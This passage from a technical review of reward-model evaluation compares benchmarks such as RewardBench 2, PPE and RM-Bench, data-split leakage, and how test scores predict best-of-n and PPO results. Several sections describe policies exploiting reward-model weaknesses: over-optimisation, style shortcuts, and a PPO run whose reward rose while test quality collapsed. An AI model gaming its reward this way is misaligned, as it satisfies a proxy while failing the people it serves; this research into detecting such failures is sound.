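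In most of RewardBench 2, each group of four responses has exactly one that is right. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a reward model can pick the best of several good responses or rank the three wrong ones sensibly. A strong policy will often produce four acceptable responses, and best-of-n selection then depends on small differences that this format doesn't test.

PPE has 32 responses per prompt, so it can plot the best-of-n curve described earlier. It records the curve's highest point and its value at n = 32. If the value at n = 32 is clearly lower, best-of-n selection is over-optimising the reward model. A pool of 32 can't reveal a decline that begins at n = 1,000.

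### Controlling length and style

Liu and colleagues made three versions of every response in RM-Bench. The first was detailed and formatted with Markdown (headings, lists and bold text). GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a second version and summarised that to make a short third version. Comparing each version of the right response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

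- **Easy:** the right response is more detailed or more heavily formatted.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response is more detailed or more heavily formatted.

A scorer that always chose the more elaborate response, and picked at random when the styles matched, would average 50%, but the separate scores would make this bias obvious.

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
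|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style only | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (best in 2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B (smallest V2 model) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 74.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (best in 2026) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

In 2024, the best reward model did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, with 28% accuracy on mathematics and 31% on code. The leading model's accuracy is now only four percentage points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

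That result covers only length and Markdown. A reward model could pass RM-Bench and still favour jargon or a confident tone. The short versions may also contain labelling errors, since a summary of a wrong answer can leave out the mistake.

A simpler check is to include a naive scorer in the comparison, such as the one in PPE that favours longer answers. It ranked 46% of all correctness pairs correctly but only 31% of the coding pairs, so the longer program in a pair was usually the wrong one. This may help explain why some reward models did worse than chance on the same coding test.

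### Testing for differing preferences

In the sets described so far, one response is assumed to be better for everyone. In RMGAP, each prompt calls for one of four styles. Zhou and Li defined five features of style (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure), each with five levels. For each task, they chose four styles that differed from one another by at least eight levels in total.

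They also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. Rewording a prompt this way should not change how the responses rank. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gave the same ranking for all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, was almost as accurate when it ranked the four responses directly, but it gave the same ranking only 16% of the time. Measuring accuracy on one wording would not have revealed this instability.

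RMGAP can't show whether a reward model detects small differences in style, because its styles differ widely. It also doesn't test whether a reward model can detect a wrong answer, because the researchers checked that all the mathematics and coding responses were correct.

Personalized RewardBench covers the preferences of individual users. Ma and colleagues took 2,830 questions from a dataset that includes each user's earlier questions and the points that user wants an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those points and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the responses that covered the points average scores of 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.7, so the two groups are similar but not equal in general quality.

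By default, the reward model is given only the question and the two responses, with no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute accuracy above 50% in this setting to overlap between what the individual wants and what most people want, and report that they found no stylistic shortcut. The default score is therefore a weak measure of personalisation.

Ma and colleagues also tested reward models with the user's earlier questions added to the prompt, which lowered accuracy. When another model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely wishes, accuracy recovered and often rose above the default.

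### Filtering ambiguous items

Most sets leave out items with no clear right answer. PPE excludes tie votes when calculating accuracy. Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of RewardBench 2 factuality items on which the two language models disagreed. They also left out kinds of safety requests on which developers disagree. Ma and colleagues instead revised responses that failed human checks, in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second, until every pair passed.

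Such filtering makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. RMB limits the problem by also removing the easiest pairs. It keeps a pair only if GPT-4's scores for the two responses differ, but by less than 2.5 points.

Removing ties also hides cases where a reward model strongly prefers one of two equally good responses. Training against such a model would push the policy towards the preferred response for no benefit. The Ties part of RewardBench 2 tests for this with questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

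For example, suppose a reward model gives two right answers, "red" and "green", scores of 3.0 and 2.2, and gives two wrong answers 2.0 and 1.9. It has ranked them correctly, but the gap between the two right answers is 0.8, while the lowest right answer is only 0.2 above the highest wrong one.

### Computing the score

RewardBench 2 gives its six domains equal weight in the overall average, so each of the 160 prompts about precise instructions counts about three times as much as each of the 495 Focus prompts. The small domains also make the average less certain. For the Skywork model that scores 84.1%, the usual formula for proportions gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points on precise instructions and 2 points on the overall average, so its 0.9-point gap behind *Skill-RM* could easily be due to chance.

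An overall average can also obscure a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Among the ten best reward models on RMB, the rankings for these two qualities had a correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at picking the most helpful response from a list (70.5%) but scored only 51.8% on harmlessness. A developer who needs a reward model for safety should check the harmlessness score separately.

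Evaluation sets also differ in how they score ties. When a language model used as a judge gives the right response and one wrong response the same top score, RewardBench 2 awards half a point, while Ma and colleagues count the tie as an error. A judge that tied in this way on 40% of prompts would score 20 percentage points higher under RewardBench 2's rule.

### How a random split of pairs leaks answers

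Developers usually make a held-out set by setting aside part of their own preference data. Choosing the pairs at random, which is the obvious method, can make a useless reward model look good.

Suppose each prompt has four responses whose true order is A, B, C, D, and annotators have compared all six pairs without error. For each prompt, the developer holds out one random pair and trains on the other five. Imagine a reward model that memorizes the training responses and scores each one by its wins minus its losses in the training comparisons, with no ability to judge the text.

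| Held-out pair | Score of the better response | Score of the worse response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 | Guess |
| A and C | 2 | 0 | Correct |
| A and D | 2 | −2 | Correct |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | Guess |
| B and D | 0 | −2 | Correct |
| C and D | −2 | −2 | Guess |

It ranks three of the six pairs correctly and the other three at random, so its expected accuracy is 75%. Under the earlier conversion, that would correspond to a Spearman correlation of about 0.69. On a new prompt, its accuracy would be 50% and its correlation zero.

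The leak gets worse with more responses per prompt. If each prompt has k responses and one pair is held out, the same scorer reaches an accuracy of 1 − 1/k, which is 89% for nine responses.

Splitting pairs at random is unlikely to avoid this overlap. RMB, for example, has about 5.6 pairs per prompt. The whole set is meant for testing, but if a developer trained on a random 90% of its pairs and tested on the rest, the chance that a typical test pair had no other pair from the same prompt in training would be about one in 40,000.

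### Splitting by prompt, rater and source

A grouped split keeps training prompts out of the test set by putting all the pairs from one prompt in the same set. Variants of a prompt have to stay together too. RMGAP has 12 prompts for each task, so splitting by exact wording could put one paraphrase in the training set and another in the test set. Zhou and Li removed near-duplicates from their original prompts by checking for identical wording and for high similarity between numerical representations of meaning. Developers can use the same method to find prompts that belong in the same group.

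Even when pairs are grouped by prompt, annotators' individual preferences can leak from the training set into the evaluation set. If one annotator likes bullet points and labels pairs in both sets, the reward model can learn that preference and score well by repeating it. Holding out every label from some annotators tests whether the model has learned any preferences that other people share.

Holding out all responses from one language model also tests whether the reward model accurately ranks responses from a model that was not in its training data.

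Holding out prompts, annotators and language models all at once leaves much of the data unusable. Suppose a developer holds out 20% of each, and both responses in every pair come from the same language model. If the data is evenly mixed, only 0.8% of pairs are new in all three ways, and only 51% share nothing with the held-out groups. The remaining 48% or so can't go in either the test set or the training set. Running a separate test for each kind of change is usually more practical, with test prompts kept out of training every time. If accuracy drops only for new annotators, the developer also knows where the problem is.

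### Sampling, labelling and reporting

For best-of-n or reinforcement learning, the most useful test responses come from the policy the developer intends to optimise. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an example with scorers for text about images. Two of them had almost the same accuracy on a public test (59.7% and 60.3%), but one was better at reducing hallucinations in best-of-n selection and the other at answering questions. Across several captioning and question-answering tests, public test accuracy did not predict how much a scorer improved selection, and the gain depended on the pool of responses.

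Random samples from one policy include many responses of nearly equal quality. Developers should keep these in the evaluation set, because they test whether the reward model can make the distinctions needed to choose between responses. Developers can report results on obviously bad responses separately, so that easy cases don't raise the main score.

At least two people should rate each response independently, without seeing the reward model's score. The developer can then estimate how reliably the ratings distinguish between responses to the same prompt, which helps separate weaknesses in the reward model from noise in the labels. For example, 400 new prompts with four responses each and two ratings per response would require 3,200 ratings. If the errors are independent, these ratings are enough to estimate a within-prompt correlation near 0.15 to within about 0.06.

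The main result should be a within-prompt correlation or accuracy with a 95% interval. To calculate the interval, the developer draws 400 prompts at random from the set of 400, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result using all the responses to each prompt drawn. The developer repeats this a thousand times and takes the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. Ma and colleagues had only one pair per question, so they could use a simpler formula, which gave margins of about 3 percentage points.

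Developers need one evaluation set for choosing between versions of a reward model and another for the final test. Suppose they compare 64 equally good versions on a test with a standard error of one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will, on average, appear about 2.3 points better than it is. Testing every version on the same prompts reduces this effect, but only a set that wasn't used to choose the version removes it.

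## Do better test scores lead to better trained models?

Reward models with higher test scores are usually better at best-of-n selection, but the scores predict the results of reinforcement learning much less well. They reliably identify bad reward models, but among decent ones, the model with the highest score can produce one of the worst policies.

Several groups have tested this by scoring a set of reward models, optimising a policy against each one and checking whether the reward models' scores agree with the policies' results. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used simulated preferences. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes an experiment with human voters, run to validate PPE. Malik and colleagues ran similar experiments for RewardBench 2, as did Ma and colleagues for Personalized RewardBench. Lai, Huang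 and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied generative reward models. All the groups except LMArena used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation method | Outcome measure | Correlation between test score and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | Seven language-model tests | 0.87 |
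| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Nine language-model tests | 0.72 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | Gold reward | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Gold reward | 0.61 |
| LMArena | 9 | DPO | 12,190 human votes | 0.71 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | PPO | Eight language-model tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | Best-of-16 | Ratings by a language model | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | Ratings by a language model | 0.37 |

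The figures for Wen and Ma are Spearman correlations and the others are Pearson. The 0.72 and 0.71 are calculated from the individual scores the two groups published, and the 0.71 uses only PPE's hard prompts.

These correlations depend heavily on which reward models each group compared. Very bad reward models do badly on everything, so including a few of them raises the correlation even if the test doesn't distinguish between the good ones.

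### The same reward models in best-of-16 and PPO

Malik and colleagues ran best-of-16 on responses from a version of Tulu 3 8B that had not yet been trained on preferences. The tests covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, chat and following instructions. RewardBench 2's factuality score was the best single predictor of the average result, and its mathematics score predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak policy because stronger ones got so many responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation of 0.87 may therefore not hold for stronger policies.

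They then trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy's average score on the nine tests was 54.1 before training. The two outcome columns in the table below show averages over different tests, so their scores can't be compared.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu 3, with Tulu preference data | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
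| Two built on Tulu 3, with Skywork data only | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately weak ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The first nine reward models differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them ended within 1.2 points of each other. The best policy came from the reward model with the second-lowest test score of the nine. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the test score and the PPO result is 0.72. Without the three weak models, it is −0.72, although the test score's correlation with best-of-16 results for the same 14 models is still 0.65.

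The negative correlation comes mainly from the three reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct. They scored highest on RewardBench 2 and in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. The effect is clear in two reward models that had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes. Training against the one built on Tulu 3 raised the policy's score by 6.3 points, while training against the one built on Llama 3.1 Instruct raised it by 0.4.

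Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same base model, so even fairly closely related models can be a poor match. Reward models built on the final version of Tulu 3 worked well with the early version as the policy. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues tried a weaker KL penalty. Mismatched training prompts did less harm. The policies trained against the two Skywork-only reward models ended one to three points below the first group.

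The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses, so poor ranking of those responses can't be the reason they failed. They may have given responses scores that were too close together to drive training, or they may have misjudged the new kinds of responses that appeared later. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to a model related to their own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

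The published PPO scores are also somewhat higher than a developer would usually get, because they come from the best checkpoint in each set of runs, and a developer usually can't tell which checkpoint is best.

Two of the weak models give a rough idea of what happens at the bottom of the range. The first ordered 51% of PPE's human-preference pairs and 52% of its correctness pairs correctly, and the policy's score after PPO was essentially unchanged at 54.2. The second ordered 62% and 54.5% correctly, and its policy's score rose to 56.4, a gain a little over a third as large as the good reward models produced. The second model only partly belongs in the correlation range of 0.1 to 0.2, because an accuracy of 54.5% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.14, but 62% would correspond to 0.37.

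### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this spread by the reward variance, which is the variance of the model's scores over the current policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses.

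To see why it matters, imagine a simple policy with one adjustable number per response, where a higher number makes that response more probable. At each step, training changes a response's number in proportion to

(probability of the response) × (its score − the average score)

The policy hardly changes if all the likely responses have nearly the same score, because the second factor is close to zero for each of them. A response that the policy almost never produces may have a very different score, but its first factor is close to zero, so it also has little effect.

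The paper proves a version of this for ordinary language models. When the reward variance is low, training starts slowly and can't speed up quickly. The time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt, each with probability 25%, and two reward models score them:

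| | True quality | Accurate scorer | Spread-out scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Response B | 2 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Response C | 3 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| Response D | 4 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 50% |
| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 0.097 |
| Average quality after best-of-2 | | 3.13 | 2.63 |

The spread-out scorer ranks the three worse responses in reverse order, and in best-of-2 it does only slightly better than random choice, which averages 2.5. But it scores the best response far above the rest, so under the update rule above, average quality initially rises 17 times as fast as with the accurate scorer.

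Multiplying the accurate scorer's scores by 30 would solve the problem here. Putting both scorers on a common scale might not solve it if the developer set that scale using a wider set of responses, because the accurate scorer could give gibberish a 0 and still score everything this policy writes between 0.50 and 0.53. GRPO usually divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation, which should help but also magnifies noise in small differences.

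The paper's main experiment trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a public reward model called ArmoRM as the gold reward. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, with between 0% and 100% of the prompts paired with the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores closer together without changing their order. After one pass through the training prompts, these were the Pearson correlations with the rise in gold reward:

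| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' responses | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The squeezed scorer had perfect accuracy, but training against it was significantly slower than training against less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes, training against one of the five trained reward models even raised the gold reward faster than training against the gold reward itself, which had a lower variance than any of the five.

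The correlations rest on only six reward models, and the negative ones for accuracy are largely due to the squeezed scorer. Among the five ordinary reward models, those with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own responses (from 59% up to 66%), so the experiment can't separate the effect of variance from that of accuracy for these five. Their order was nearly reversed for accuracy on other models' responses. The reward model that was least accurate on the policy's own responses was the most accurate of the five on other models' responses, at 76%, so a test set made only of other models' responses would have ranked it first.

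High variance is useful only if the scores are accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest gain in its own scores but not in the gold reward, because it ranked outputs poorly. The reward model that raised the gold reward most differed from policy to policy. In longer runs, training against a trained reward model made the gold reward level off sooner than training against the gold reward itself, and sometimes made it fall. Policies trained against accurate reward models reached a given quality with less KL divergence.

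### Why PPE's rank correlations predicted almost nothing

In PPE's validation experiment, nine reward models each picked a better and a worse response from 16 candidates for each of 8,000 prompts. PPE then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's picks, and visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the trained models' responses without knowing which model wrote which.

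LMArena found that pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of how people rated the trained models. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. In the published scores for hard prompts, accuracy correlates with the final ratings at 0.71, and the Spearman measure at −0.05.

This doesn't mean rank correlations are a bad way to test reward models. PPE's Spearman and Kendall measures compare two rankings of 20 language models, one implied by the reward model's choices and one by human votes. They don't measure whether the reward model can rank several responses to one prompt.

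A reward model can rank language models correctly even if it ranks individual responses little better than chance. Suppose people prefer language model X's response to Y's in 60% of comparisons. A reward model also scores X's response higher 60% of the time, but its choices are independent of people's. It gets the win rate right and ranks X above Y, but it agrees with people on only 52% of the pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

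On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest Spearman correlation with the human ranking of language models (0.95) of the nine reward models, but the lowest pairwise accuracy (56.6%). The policy trained on its choices was rated 1,173 and the untrained policy 1,178, a difference well within the margin of error. Athene-RM-70B had the highest accuracy (66.6%), and its policy had the highest rating (1,216). On the usual Arena scale, people would prefer that policy to the untrained one about 55% of the time.

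Accuracy in a reward model's weaker categories predicted the ratings better than average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. LMArena suggests that training can exploit a weakness in any category. However, nine reward models are too few to settle such comparisons. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.09 to 0.93 by Fisher's method, and the highest of many correlations tends to be an overestimate. DPO on a fixed set of responses leaves less room for over-optimisation than PPO does, so the results may not carry over to PPO.

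### Ten reward models with simulated preferences

Wen and colleagues avoided the cost of human votes by training ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels reversed. Each one in turn supplied the gold reward while the other nine served as imperfect reward models, giving 90 combinations. They measured the result as

(gold reward after optimising against the imperfect model − starting gold reward) / (gold reward after optimising against the gold model − starting gold reward)

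For best-of-n, this measure is the same as recovery. It correlated with accuracy at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty, but reward models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results.

With five responses per prompt, they could also test the within-prompt Spearman correlation, which PPE's experiment left out. It predicted the results slightly better than accuracy on a single pair per prompt:

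| Test measure | Correlation with best-of-n result | Correlation with PPO result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one pair per prompt | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt Spearman, five responses | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The difference between accuracy and Spearman correlation is too small to matter. Calibration error, which measures how far a reward model's predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies, was nearly useless for predicting how good the trained model would be. A reward model can therefore give realistic probabilities without being better for optimisation.

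Taking the test responses from the policy did not consistently help. Compared with using RewardBench's original responses, it lowered the correlation with best-of-n results from 0.75 to 0.64 and raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65. This seems to conflict with the experiments on reward variance, where accuracy on other models' responses was misleading. The results probably differ because the reward models had different kinds of errors. Wen and colleagues reversed labels at random, which should do similar damage whoever wrote the responses. But reward models trained on different kinds of responses have different weaknesses, which a test can reveal only if it includes the kinds of responses they misjudge.

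The choice of prompts had a clearer effect. For best-of-n on mathematics problems, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the result, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. Matching the test prompts to the task mattered much less for PPO, possibly because training on one kind of prompt also changes the policy's responses to others.

The gold model had the same architecture and size as the reward models trained to imitate it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that researchers usually make the gold model much larger, to mimic human preferences too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Real reward models may therefore fail in ways that the ten in this experiment could not.

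### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model can choose the better response for a bad reason. For example, it might prefer a comforting reply to someone upset about a failed presentation because the reply uses bullet points. Lai and colleagues tested whether checking the reward model's reasoning would make its test score a better predictor of the trained model's quality.

They had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each correct choice, using human comments where the dataset included them. Gemini then judged whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. Their fidelity score is the share of all pairs in which the reward model chose correctly and its explanation passed this check.

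Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with similar accuracy on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. RRM-32B chose correctly in 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B in 74.1%. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that failed the check, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each reward model with PPO, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy's test results improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

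Across all the reward models (apparently seven), label accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the policy's average result, while the fidelity score correlated at 0.95. The gap was similar on pairs from RewardBench 2 (0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 for fidelity) and larger on pairs from PPE (0.22 and 0.96).

Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B. The published scores for the other six reward models give correlations on HelpSteer3 of 0.81 for label accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity. On the other two datasets, the correlations are about 0.65 for label accuracy, and 0.81 and 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlations, but six reward models are too few to show that the difference is real.

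The six are also closely related. Two are Qwen3 models without further training, two are versions trained to choose correctly, and two are versions trained to pass the reasoning check as well. Training the 14-billion-parameter model only to choose correctly lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy's average result rose slightly, from 59.1 to 59.4. Training it to do both raised the fidelity score to 54.0% and the policy's result to 61.7. Checking the reasoning is a promising way to detect a reward model like RRM-32B, whose choices on the test pairs look fine, but it doesn't apply to standard reward models, which output only a number.

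### Six reward models and a very small policy

Ma and colleagues used a policy with half a billion parameters, so that improvements would come from the reward model and not from the policy's ability. A larger language model scored how well each response covered the points the user wanted. The Spearman correlation between these scores and accuracy on Personalized RewardBench was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older sets of personal preferences, the correlations were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14.

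With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. The narrow confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues report are for the accuracy of each reward model, measured on hundreds of pairs, and don't include the uncertainty from comparing only six models.

The result depends largely on one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B. It was the least accurate of the six, ordering between 49% and 59% of pairs correctly in each subject area, but it came second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Without it, the correlations would be higher, at 0.70 and 0.90. The most accurate reward model, InternLM2-7B, came first both times.

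All six reward models improved the policy's responses in best-of-16. Results from PPO without a KL penalty were much less predictable. The average rating more than doubled with two reward models, from 0.14 to 0.33, and fell below its starting value with two others. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the rating rose to 0.36 on lifestyle questions but fell to 0.02 on society questions, even though the reward model was more accurate on society questions.

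### Choosing a measure for each use

The best-supported measures for best-of-n are pairwise accuracy and rank correlation among several responses to the same prompt, using prompts like those the policy will receive. Wen and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of human comparisons, collecting more responses per prompt predicted best-of-n results better than collecting more prompts, though the advantage faded quickly when the number of comparisons was small. The spread of the scores doesn't matter for best-of-n if there are few ties.

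Pairwise accuracy also suits a reward model that labels data for DPO. PPE's results suggest checking accuracy in the weakest category as well as the average. A correlation between rankings of whole language models is appropriate for comparing language models, but not for choosing a reward model for training.

A developer choosing a reward model for reinforcement learning needs more than one measure. Accuracy can rule out reward models near chance. The developer can then score a batch of the policy's own responses to see whether scores for the same prompt differ enough, and favour reward models built on a model closely related to the policy. Which test pairs are most informative also depends on how the reward model will be used. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, PPO results depended most on telling very good responses from average ones, because training moves the policy towards high-scoring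 responses, while best-of-n results depended more on telling average responses from poor ones.

Even together, these checks can't replace training a policy and measuring its quality. But scoring an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes, while each of Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments took two days on 16 GPUs. It makes sense to use the quick tests to pick a few reward models and then train a policy against each.

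## What improves the ranking of new outputs?

In the studies below, better training data produced the largest gains on unfamiliar test sets. Reward models that reason before scoring do better on some hard tests, but they need much more compute to run. Changing the loss usually helps less, and correcting one shortcut can strengthen another. Most of these studies started with reward models well above chance, so their gains may not carry over to a model with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

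### Better training data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that better data improves the ranking of new outputs. The two reward models in this table started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the newer one learned from far more data, selected much more carefully.

| Test | 2024 model, about 80,000 pairs | 2025 model, 26 million pairs |
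|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 71.8% | 84.1% |
| PPE human preferences | 62.2% | 77.3% |
| PPE correctness | 62.5% | 83.4% |
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 49.3% | 86.5% |
| Average of seven tests | 69.1% | 85.8% |

The gain on RewardBench 2 is especially convincing because most of that test's prompts were previously unreleased, which makes contamination less likely.

The researchers pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources. In the first stage, annotators checked labels under a strict protocol that required them to look up factual claims and have code run. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the results, tested it on the human-checked pairs, and searched the pool for more pairs like the difficult ones. They added up to eight new pairs for each error, and one for a pair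 that the model ordered correctly with 90% probability. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The second stage needed no human work. If the reward model already agreed with a pair's label, the pair stayed in. Otherwise, language models decided which response was better. A separate reward model trained only on human-checked pairs further filtered the pairs.

A smaller experiment compared ways of having people check the labels:

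| What annotators had | Average test score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full protocol | 74.2 |

Each version used a different subset of pairs, and reward models trained on the three subsets had differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. The 0.4-point gain from basic checking could therefore be noise, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is too large to be explained this way. Filtering by language models without human-checked examples added only 0.1 points.

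Without this checking, adding 12 million pairs in an early version of the project did not produce a better model than the starting one. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the mixture at that point, was enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to score higher than the best earlier public model, which had 70 billion parameters. Many of the discarded pairs seem to have been mislabelled, because adding some of them back with their labels reversed raised the final average from 85.8% to 88.6%.

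Even so, broad preference data did not teach the 2025 model to adapt reliably to a requested style, as its RMGAP result showed.

### Ratings, preferences and their strength

The choice between ratings and preferences seems to matter less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. Ratings beat the plain Bradley–Terry loss in the matched comparison by Wang and colleagues (93.0% against 91.5%), but that loss ignores how strongly annotators preferred a response. Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by that strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

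weighted loss = −m · log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Multiplying the loss by how strongly annotators preferred the better response raised accuracy from 91.5% to 92.7%. For example, if the better response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 when annotators called it slightly better and 0.38 when they called it much better. Subtracting the preference strength from the score difference instead, which requires a wider margin for stronger preferences, left accuracy at 91.5%.

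Ratings and preferences worked best together. Training first on ratings and then on weighted preferences gave 93.7%, and moving the parameters further in the direction the second step had moved them raised this to 94.1%. All of these results come from RewardBench, where the standard error is about half a point, so several of the differences could be due to chance. They also don't show that the combination helps on harder or less familiar data.

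### Training on the reward model's own errors

A reward model can also help find examples that would improve it. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

REFORM searches for good responses that the reward model underrates, using a policy that has learned to write the kind of response people prefer. At each step, it picks one of the policy's most likely next tokens that lowers the reward while keeping the text reasonably fluent. It searches for overrated bad responses the same way, but uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and picks tokens that raise the reward. It keeps a new response only if the reward model now ranks the pair incorrectly. REFORM ran this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, added the failures to the training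 data with corrected labels, and retrained the reward model.

Researchers tested REFORM on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, a safety dataset. A language model altered the test responses by padding them, repeating or capitalising harmful phrases, or misspelling harmful words. On average, these changes reduced the reward model's accuracy less after training with REFORM than after ordinary training, and accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed about the same.

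These are altered versions of familiar data, so the test doesn't show better ranking in new domains. REFORM also relies on the first policy writing good responses and the second writing bad ones. If the reward model and the policy are both weak, a low score might be correct, and treating it as an error would add a wrong label. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new examples, which would reduce this risk.

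### Changing the loss or the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace overfitting mainly to one way in which a reward model widens the margins on its training pairs. A reward model's score is the product of a fixed set of weights w and the internal state h at the end of the response:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) = |w| · |h| · cos θ

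Here θ is the angle between the two vectors. Training can make a score more extreme by lengthening h without changing its direction. Hong and colleagues found that the lengths of the h vectors became too spread out during training.

One remedy adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch don't add up to zero. Suppose one pair has scores of 103 and 100, and another has scores of −2 and −5. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same as for two pairs that each have scores of 1.5 and −1.5, because the gap within every pair is 3. But the first set adds up to 196 and the second to zero, so the penalty discourages extreme scores like those in the first set. It doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, because a positive offset on one prompt can cancel a negative offset on another.

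Hong and colleagues tested the method on familiar and new prompts, each with responses from familiar and new language models. It beat the alternatives in all four combinations, and with high-quality data it improved accuracy on RM-Bench by more than 5 points. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model cut response length by 40% and raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate by 7%. The penalty adds no information about which response is better, so it can't correct bad labels.

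GRM, a 2024 method, was also designed to protect the language model's internal state, so that preference training would not distort what the model had already learned about language. It kept the model's text-generation layer and continued to train it alongside the new score.

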